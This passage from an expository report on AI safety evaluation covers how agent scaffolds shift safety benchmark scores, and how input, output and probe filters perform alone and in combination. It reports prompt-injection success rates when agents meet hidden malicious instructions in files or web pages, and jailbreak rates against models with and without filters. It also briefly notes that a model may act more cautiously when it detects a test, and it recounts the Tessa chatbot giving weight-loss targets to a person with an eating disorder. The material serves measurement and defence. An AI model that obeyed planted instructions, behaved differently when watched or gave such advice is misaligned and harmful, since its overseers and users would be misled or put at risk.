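Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared direct calls with versions of these three scaffolds. The study used the February 2026 versions of six models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered questions from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | An answer counts as safe if the model |
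|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | picks the right person, or "unknown" if the passage does not say |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | picks the true statement over common misconceptions |
| Sycophancy | 500 | picks the option that resists the user's stated view |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones |

The first three are multiple-choice, and a program extracted the answer letter. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the fourth. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, and added the sycophancy items in a later addendum. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

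| Setup | Safe answers | Difference from direct calls, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent review | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

On this mix of questions, map-reduce led to about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. ReAct's small effect is less surprising given how the scaffold worked. Its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt itself, and it called the model again only after a tool call. Of the 14,441 ReAct runs with the relevant logs, 3,517 included a tool call. In the other three-quarters, ReAct differed from a direct call mainly in its instructions.

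### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. If they do not, the true difference may still be large, because a small study cannot rule out much. To show that two setups are practically the same, a researcher needs an equivalence test. This means first fixing a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then checking whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction.

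The standard method is to run two one-sided tests, one against a fall as large as the margin and one against a rise as large. If each test has an error rate of 5%, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Gringras set the margin in advance at 2 percentage points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. The 90% interval was −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for multi-agent review. Both intervals lie inside the margin and exclude zero, so the two scaffolds probably lower the pooled score, but by less than 2 points.

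The margin has the same role as ε in the condition for applying a bare model's result to a system. A margin of 2 points would be far too wide for the pharmacy in that example.

### What the small averages hide

The pooled result for multi-agent review combines a large fall on one benchmark with rises on others. The table gives the change from direct calls in percentage points, and an asterisk marks the results that pass the equivalence test:

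| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent review | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21* | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63* | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28* | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48* | +6.68 |

Only four of the twelve results pass. Six models answered the BBQ, TruthfulQA and refusal items, and five had usable results for sycophancy. Weighting the multi-agent column by the number of answers gives

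(4,800 × −7.55 + 4,902 × 4.13 + 2,500 × 2.06 + 3,000 × −0.48) / 15,202 ≈ −0.8

which is the pooled figure. A different mix of benchmarks would give a different average from the same behaviour. With twice as many TruthfulQA questions, for instance, multi-agent review would appear to improve safety slightly.

The critic is told to look for bias, which plausibly explains the fall on BBQ. With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on items where the passage states the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on items where it does not and "unknown" is correct. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only their wording. With neutral wording, every model's BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of its accuracy with direct calls. Wording that pressed the model hard to reconsider possible bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and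 22.0 for Mistral. A similar push to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six.

As with the quantized copies, an average over models can hide opposite changes. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the pooled score by only 0.4 points:

| Model | Non-sycophantic, direct | Non-sycophantic, map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
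| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

A company choosing between Opus and Llama using direct calls would see a gap of 38 points, but the gap is 2.4 points inside this map-reduce scaffold.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the models' sub-questions, some of which repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. The final answer was sycophantic in 74.6% of cases when a sub-question mentioned such a detail and in 60.3% when none did. Opus's sub-questions included these details in half of all items, and Llama's in about a quarter. That fits the two models' opposite changes, but it is only a correlation, because the items in which a model repeats the user's opinions may also be the ones in which it is more likely to agree anyway.

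### Lost answer options

Gringras logged what each model call received because the study's largest drop in score was on TruthfulQA under map-reduce. In 150 map-reduce runs, option labels such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the questions, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers were therefore almost always answering open-ended questions, and the reducer had to match their answers to the options.

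Gringras then tested a variant that added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. Five models answered 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ items:

| Model | Safe answers of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
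| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options therefore seem to explain much of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama. Some of the recovery may come from the added note itself, since it also changed the workers' instructions. Longer reasoning is unlikely to have caused the original drop. On a similar set of 200 items, asking the models to reason at length without splitting the question changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

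Other map-reduce software may not have this fault. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has a map-reduce chain whose workers also receive the original question. On 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, that chain lost 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28.

Pharmacy customers rarely list four options, so part of the 7.3-point drop comes from the test's multiple-choice format. But splitting a question can also remove facts that customers supply, like the warfarin in the example. A multiple-choice benchmark is a poor way to measure how often that happens, because losing the options and losing the facts both lower the same score.

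### Answer formats and graders

The lost options raised the question of how much the answer format matters without any splitting. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in two forms, with options and without, and collected 4,400 answers:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Gap in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
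| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The question format can also change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on multiple-choice questions (57.1%), and Opus was the least sycophantic on open ones (75.0%).

Half of these answers came from a scaffold in which three workers each received the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. This scaffold made almost no difference within each format. On the multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On the open questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

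A program graded the letter answers and a judge model graded the open answers, so the gaps combine any change in behaviour with any difference between graders. A uniformly lenient judge would not explain the lower open-ended score on MMLU, but the judge could still be lenient on some benchmarks and strict on others. The comparison on facts about AI rests on ten questions, and its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points, so it is weak evidence either way. Gringras's forum post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave the BBQ gap as 16.2 points in February 2026, but the October revision reduced it to 4.8.

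An earlier version of the study graded the XSTest and OR-Bench items by searching for refusal phrases. Gringras later compared this keyword grader with the judge model on five exploratory findings and found that it would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, it showed DeepSeek becoming softer on borderline requests by 14.2 points, while the judge showed a change of 3.6 points in the other direction. It also put the rate at which map-reduce workers leaked information at 39.3%, while the judge put it at 4.4%. Scaffolds make such errors more likely because they produce long, explanatory refusals that a keyword search can mistake for partial compliance.

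The two graders' agreement on 11,622 answers was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the judge and a second judge model, Opus 4.6, was much higher, at 0.86 on 3,451 rechecked records, although two models can make the same mistakes.

Extracting the answer letter from a reply can also fail. In a side test of commercial frameworks, the extraction program fell back on any capital letter that stood alone, so it read "I can determine that..." as the answer "I". With this fault, a framework that encouraged long replies and one that encouraged single letters scored 48 points apart. Restricting the program to valid letters cut the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the fault by reading the replies alongside their scores.

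### Shares of variance and the reliability of one safety score

Gringras also calculated that the benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in the 60,112 results and the scaffold 0.5%. The combination of scaffold and benchmark explains a further 1.5%, because a scaffold can raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another.

A 7-point fall in the average safety rate is compatible with the setup explaining only 0.5% of the variance. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and at an overall safety rate of 73.7% the variance of the answers is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The variance among the four setups' average rates is about 0.0009, which is less than half a per cent of that. Most of the variation is between individual answers, so even a serious change in the average explains a tiny share. The effect can be much larger for a single model and benchmark, as with DeepSeek, whose TruthfulQA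 score varied by 47.5 points between its best and worst setups.

If results depend this much on the benchmark, it is unclear whether one overall safety score per model means anything. The generalizability coefficient, G, measures this. Suppose another tester repeated the study with four other benchmarks and four other scaffolds. If the same models came out ahead by similar amounts, the average would reflect something stable about the models, and G would be near 1. If the order depended entirely on which tests the tester happened to choose, G would be 0. As a formula,

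G = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the stable differences between models, and E is the variance that the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds to their averages. Gringras estimated V at about 0.00069 and G at 0.251, which implies that E is about 0.0021. Taking square roots, the stable differences between models are typically about 2.6 points, and the choice of tests shifts a model's average relative to the others by about 4.5.

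The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on the five models with complete data. Its 95% interval runs from 0.000 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). The February post gave G as 0.000 and concluded that no composite score from these data was reliable. The October revision supports a weaker claim, that nobody can tell from these data whether a composite score is reliable. Gringras argues that this is reason enough not to base a deployment decision on a composite score. Averaging over more tests should help, and Gringras extrapolates that a study with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would reach a G of about 0.51.

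### Limits of the study

Bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals are proxies for safety. Gringras did not test whether scaffolds change a model's ability to help with weapons or its tendency to deceive its operators. The size of the effects on these four benchmarks does not indicate how large the effects on either would be.

Gringras built simple scaffolds for the experiment, without the web search, memory or document retrieval that many products have. The near-zero result for ReAct therefore applies to an agent with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search, and may not hold for one that can browse the web. Each scaffold also had its own prompts, so the main comparison cannot separate the effect of structure from the effect of prompt wording.

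Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Small choices about prompts and answer extraction could have favoured Opus. Leaving it out reduces the fall under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, still far outside the margin, and makes the small effects of the other two scaffolds statistically insignificant. An independent team could determine whether the software favoured Opus by repeating the work with software that another model helped to write.

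### Scaffolds built for real work

Researchers have since tested scaffolds that other people built for practical use. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, took five scaffolds for chemistry and biology and sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, with and without each scaffold. They made three attempts at each request and counted it as a success if at least one reply was harmful. The table gives the change in percentage points for plain requests, without any attempt to trick the model:

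| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

The rate of harmful replies changed by 4 percentage points or less, which is at most two requests, in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and scaffold. The largest change described here was 70 points, for GPT-5.2 inside DrugAgent. GPT-5.2 gave a harmful reply to 2% of the requests when called directly, 72% inside DrugAgent, and 2% inside STELLA. A laboratory would not have expected the DrugAgent result from either the model's direct results or the average over scaffolds.

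GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the four, did not get worse in any scaffold when the requests were plain. With an adaptive attack, which rewrites each request in response to the previous reply, its rate of harmful replies rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%, depending on the scaffold. Lee and colleagues ran that attack only once. GPT-5.5 judged all the replies, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones were correct, so the figures are a better measure of willingness to help than of danger. Lee and colleagues did not identify which part of DrugAgent causes the problem.

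Some risks exist only inside a scaffold. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, gave agents 128 ordinary office and computing tasks in which a file, web page, message or other material contained a hidden malicious instruction. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's aim in three open agent programs:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
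| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 is the safest of the four models in Nanobot but only the third safest in OpenClaw. Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes cuts GLM-5.2's attack success rate by 31 points and raises DeepSeek's by 11. The model still matters, since Kimi is the least safe in all three scaffolds, though only narrowly in Hermes. Completing tasks did not mean that an agent was safe. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 finished 95.3% of its tasks but did what the attacker wanted in more than half of its runs. Bai and colleagues also used a judge model to assess every run, but it could check logs of tool calls and changes to files as well as what the agent said.

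A scaffold can also make a system safer. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) had an AI coding agent repeatedly rewrite scaffold code without changing the models' weights. Scaffolds optimized only for accuracy scored 0.569 on a safety measure that counts both refusing unsafe requests and helping with harmless ones, while those also optimized for safety and low cost scored 0.781. A developer who tunes a scaffold only for accuracy may be giving up safety that the same model could provide.

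### One model, two setups: ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent example of a scaffold effect is a capability result on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, according to the *Results* table from ARC Prize, which runs the test. It needed a special setup to do so (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

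ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups with results for the previous model. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that the company designed for its own model. For GPT-6 Astra, these keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The scores depend on how much reasoning the tester allows:

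| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning setting shifts the score by up to 45 points on the standard harness, but by about 3 with the adapter. A tester measuring how much this model gains from extra reasoning would reach opposite conclusions with the two setups. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

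The two setups followed a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers fit their harnesses to each model, while this one was deliberately generic. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without companies' own settings keeps the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter comes closer to what a customer of one company can get. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately and labels each with its harness.

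The second question usually matters more for a test of dangerous capabilities. If these games measured hacking skill, the standard harness would score GPT-6.2 Astra 30 points below what it can do in a product that preserves its reasoning. Evaluators try to bring out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. For an agent, much of that effort goes into the scaffold.

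## Input and output filters

Testing a model alone can miss harm that a scaffold adds, and it can also find harm that a filter would stop. In an automated test by Anthropic, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude alone, and 4.4% succeeded when filters checked its inputs and outputs. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar comparison for a cybersecurity model from Cisco. The model alone refused or safely answered 92% of 400 harmful prompts. Adding LlamaGuard, a separate moderation model, as the developers recommend, raised this to 99%, which cut the failure rate from 8% to 1%.

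Companies can change filters quickly. Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). About five weeks later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many harmless requests had triggered them, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

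### Where filters sit and what they read

| Type | When it runs | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | before the model | the user's message |
| Output filter | during or after the reply | the reply alone |
| Exchange classifier | before and during the reply | the message, then the reply together with it |
| Probe | while the model runs | the model's internal numbers |
| Action gate | before an agent's tool call | the proposed action |

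An output filter that reads only the reply cannot determine whether "Yes, you can take both" is dangerous, because that depends on which medicines the customer named. An exchange classifier can, because it reads the prompt and reply together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first checks the prompt and then rechecks the conversation every few tokens as the model writes.

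A probe works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally for each token. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Here a is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed a. Only the model's operator can install a probe, so a pharmacy that calls a model through another company's API cannot.

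Cunningham and colleagues combine these parts in two stages. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check, which makes the final decision. According to Anthropic, this arrangement adds about 1% to the computation required. An earlier version used a small language model as the first stage and passed about 10% of traffic to the second. An evaluator who tested that first stage alone might conclude that the product refuses one request in ten, although the first stage never refuses anything.

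### How a verdict becomes an action

Other software has to act on a filter's verdict. Often the filter is a language model that writes its verdict in a fixed format, such as an "is_safe" field with the value true or false. A parser reads the field and either delivers the answer or replaces it with a refusal. If the parser can't read the verdict, the system may block the answer (failing closed) or deliver it (failing open). When a system fails closed, every formatting error looks like a success on a test with only harmful prompts.

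The software may also fail to act on a correct verdict. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) tested their filtering system on 200 harmful prompts. When a rejection by the input filter ended the request, the system stopped 81.5% of the harmful requests. When the software logged the rejection but let the request continue, the system stopped only 54.0%, although the input filter's verdicts were the same.

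Some filters can also refer actions for human review. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested filters for AI agents on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. GPT-5.5, one of the judge models, referred 47 of those 560 for review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it does not. Changing how reviews were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. The second figure is the relevant one for a product with no staff to review actions.

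### What happened to Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa as a rule-based program for women at risk of an eating disorder. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, a study of a similar chatbot, reports that conversations with Tessa reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women.

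Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Cass's founder says NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive says nobody told the charity about it and the charity would not have approved it.

Tessa's role changed too. In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it was closing the helpline and would move towards Tessa as an automated resource. In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked the chatbot how it supported people with eating disorders. It went on to give her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots. The earlier research had tested a scripted product, so its results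 did not cover the generative feature.

It is less clear which component produced each bad answer. In October 2022 another specialist complained that Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass attributes that reply to the prewritten script, and one of Tessa's designers denies that her team wrote it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included a "proprietary AI algorithm" and once answered a despairing message with cheerful praise. The cheerful reply is weak evidence, since a scripted chatbot can also pick the wrong script. A log of which component produced each reply would have resolved these disputes.

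### Six designs on 100 prompts

Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, tested whether simple safeguards could stop such advice. They describe Tessa as a scripted chatbot without generative AI, which conflicts with Cass's account, but their own test used a generative model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B. Another model wrote 50 prompts that sought dieting advice or similarly unsafe content, and 50 harmless ones about coping and treatment. The table shows the results for the harmful prompts, with cost in tokens relative to the first design:

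| Design | Blocked of 50 | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic instructions, no safeguards | 2 | 4% | 1.0 |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 22% | 1.4 |
| Fixed keyword filter on inputs | 26 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Model judging the input | 50 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Model judging the output | 50 | 100% | 2.1 |
| One call that writes an answer and a verdict | 50 | 100% | 1.5 |

The strict system prompt relied mostly on a small model that often failed to follow it. The keyword filter could match only wording that its designers had listed. The judge models did much better, although the study reports 50 for the input judge in its table and 47 in its text. The text attributes the three misses to cases where the harm was in the answer rather than the question.

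Reddy and Reddy recorded how many harmless prompts each design flagged but do not report the numbers. A filter that blocked everything would also score 50 out of 50. Blocking harmless prompts is a practical concern with the last design, because it fails closed and depends on a small model to write its verdict in the right format. The study supports the claim that judging the content worked better than keywords on these prompts, but the charity cannot learn from it whether people seeking help would still get answers.

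### Measuring the parts and the whole

Zhou and colleagues measured both. Their system, SafeShield, surrounds the small model Qwen3-4B with an input filter, a classifier that routes requests by intent, a document search and an output filter. They removed stages and tried 400 harmful prompts from the benchmark HarmBench:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Harmful prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 15.75% | 84.2% |
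| Routing and search, no filters | 16.5% | 71.8% |
| Without the input filter | 6.75% | 81.2% |
| Without the output filter | 0.25% | 99.5% |
| Full system | 0.25% | 99.5% |

The study scored the two measures separately, so they do not add up to 100%. The output filter clearly helps when there is no input filter but seems useless when there is one, so its value depends on the rest of the system. Routing and search also seem to have a drawback, since adding them without filters cut the rejection rate by 12 points, though the rate of successful attacks barely changed.

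Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. SafeShield's document search placed the right passage among its top three results for all 400 test questions. In another experiment, the researchers kept the search running but withheld its passages from the output filter, which needed them to check whether answers matched the evidence. The filter's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, and the share of answers it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%.

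*The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents' memory, describes a more obvious fault. When the researchers wrapped four defences around one another, one lost access to the stored memories and failed on every question, which they fixed before the reported runs. A fault that returned wrong results instead of crashing could have been mistaken for a real finding.

### The arithmetic of two filters

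Suppose a system has two filters, either of which can block a request, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first filter lets 100 through. If the filters' errors are independent, the second blocks 90 of those, so together they miss 1%. If both filters miss the same requests, the second blocks none of the 100, and together they still miss 10%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the filters' miss rates on the same inputs are p₁ and p₂, the share that both miss is

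p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With two rates of 10% this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Separate tests of the two filters supply p₁ and p₂ but reveal nothing about ρ. To find it, a tester has to run both filters on the same requests.

Two filters' errors can be correlated even if the filters share no code or data. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are easy, and both filters catch all of them. The other 20% are hard, and each filter independently misses half of them. Each filter then misses 10% of harmful requests overall, but both miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%, which is five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall.

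Yang's measurements on the 560 dangerous actions come close to both cases:

| Pair | Misses alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judge models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a judge model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The correlation between the two judges' errors was about 0.43. Judges from different companies also made correlated errors. The fixed rules, 174 text patterns that use no model, made largely different mistakes. Yang found no correlation between the rules' errors and those of any judge, but there was too little data for the result to pass an equivalence test, so independence remains unproven. The actions also came from a fixed collection, and an attacker who adapted to the filters could do better.

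A filter's score alone is a poor guide to what it will add to a pipeline. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud computing, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. But when added to any three of the four judges, the improved rules caught the same actions as the old ones. Independence alone isn't enough either, since the standard rules missed 52.9% on a collection of cloud and infrastructure tasks they did not target.

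### Wrongly blocked requests

Each added filter can also block harmless requests. How the software combines verdicts determines the trade-off. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags | 1% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% | 0.01% |

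A two-stage system like that of Cunningham and colleagues works broadly like the second row, so its first stage has to be very sensitive.

SafeShield shows how much the mix of requests matters. On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, it blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones, against 69.0% for the bare model, but it allowed only 89.5% of the harmless ones, against 98.5%. Its overall accuracy was five points higher. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, the two are equally accurate when

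98.5(1 − h) + 69.0h = 89.5(1 − h) + 88.0h

which gives h = 9/28, or about 32%. A pharmacy receives far fewer harmful requests than that, so SafeShield would make more errors in total than the bare model. It might still be the better choice, because a dangerous dose is worse than an unnecessary refusal. The pharmacy needs both error rates to decide.

Real traffic gives the most useful estimate of wrongly blocked requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues later ran their newer system on live traffic, logging its verdicts without acting on them, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. At 100,000 harmless requests a day, these rates would mean roughly 380 and 50 wrongly blocked requests, respectively.

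False-alarm rates do not transfer easily to other requests or settings. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, four of which they had set to block only 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. They estimated from the individual results that the combination would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. In Yang's study, the operator's records list the same version of Claude Sonnet for two runs with different instructions and batch sizes. The model raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one run and on 76 in the other.

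### Perfect scores on small tests

If a filter's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of 50 independent harmful prompts is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. A score of 50 out of 50, like those in the Tessa study, is therefore compatible with a filter that misses one harmful request in 17. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 harmful prompts with no misses.

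This calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the product will receive, but prompts written for a test are not. SafeShield let one attack in 400 succeed on HarmBench, but on the researchers' own broader set it handled only 195 of 240 harmful or adversarial scenarios correctly. In a further test, it blocked 104 of 107 handwritten prompts. Zhou and colleagues call that test a diagnostic stress test and "not a coverage guarantee".

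Yang's results show a similar contrast. Each pairing of rules and a judge caught all 129 dangerous actions in the collection that developers had used to tune the rules, but missed between one and seven of the 87 in the cloud collection, depending on the judge and on whether a request for review counted as a catch.

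## Scoring and the calibration of the measuring chain

Results for filters and scaffolds also depend on how the tester scored them. Yang's conclusions depended on how requests for review were counted, and Gringras's changed with the choice of grader. Metrology, the science of measurement, offers methods for separating an instrument's errors from the properties of what it measures. Many of these methods also work for AI evaluations, but they rely on agreed reference values, which AI safety mostly lacks.

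### From a microphone to a score

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organisations, publishes the field's standard vocabulary. JCGM's *[VIM3] 3.10 measuring chain* defines a measuring chain as the elements that form a single path for the signal from a sensor to an output element. Its example is a sound meter with five parts. Each has a rough counterpart in a test of the pharmacy assistant:

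| Sound meter | What the part does | Counterpart in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | turns sound into a voltage | test items and software that obtain a reply and record it |
| Attenuator | weakens a strong signal so that later parts can handle it | limit on the length of a reply |
| Electrical filter | removes unwanted frequencies | parser, which looks for the answer and ignores the rest |
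| Amplifier | strengthens the signal | grader, which turns a difference of a few words into a 0 or a 1 |
| Voltmeter | shows a number | program that averages the grades |

A length limit is only loosely like an attenuator. An attenuator weakens the whole signal by the same factor, so an engineer can undo its effect by multiplying, but no later calculation can restore the end of a long reply once the limit has cut it off. If the model reasons before it answers, the lost text includes the answer.

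A sound meter is clearly separate from the sound it measures, but in an AI evaluation the boundary between the instrument and the thing measured depends on the measurand, the metrologists' term for the quantity someone intends to measure. If the measurand is how often the pharmacy assistant misreads customers' photos, the resizer is part of the system under test, and the errors it causes belong in the result. If the measurand is how well the bare model reads labels, the resizer is part of the measuring chain and its blur is a measurement error, so the same score can be right for the first purpose and wrong for the second.

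JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* warns that the quantity someone measures may differ from the intended one. A steel rod is longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, the temperature for which its length is specified. A voltmeter can lower the voltage of the battery it is measuring. An engineer can correct for the rod's expansion, and can calculate the battery's undisturbed voltage from the internal resistances of the battery and the voltmeter. Testing can also change a model's behaviour, for example if the model becomes more cautious when it detects a test, but there is no comparable formula for calculating how it would have behaved with a customer.

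### Calibration and traceability

Calibration, as JCGM defines it, has two steps. The tester first applies known values and records what the instrument shows, with uncertainties for both, then uses the relation between them to turn new readings into results. Suppose a kitchen scale shows 103 g for a 100 g weight and 206 g for a 200 g weight. A reading of 154.5 g then means 150 g. Altering the scale itself so that it shows the right number is a separate operation, called adjustment.

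The 100 g weight needs calibration too, and so does the instrument used to check it. According to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, a result is traceable if a documented, unbroken series of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding some uncertainty. For example, laboratories can trace their results to national standards that NIST maintains. Traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose, or that nobody made a mistake.

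Most benchmark scores are raw readings that nobody has converted into measurement results, because nobody has recorded what score the same measuring chain gives a system with a known failure rate.

### One model at three institutes

Laboratories without a known reference value can still measure the same object and compare their readings. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes such a comparison. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta.

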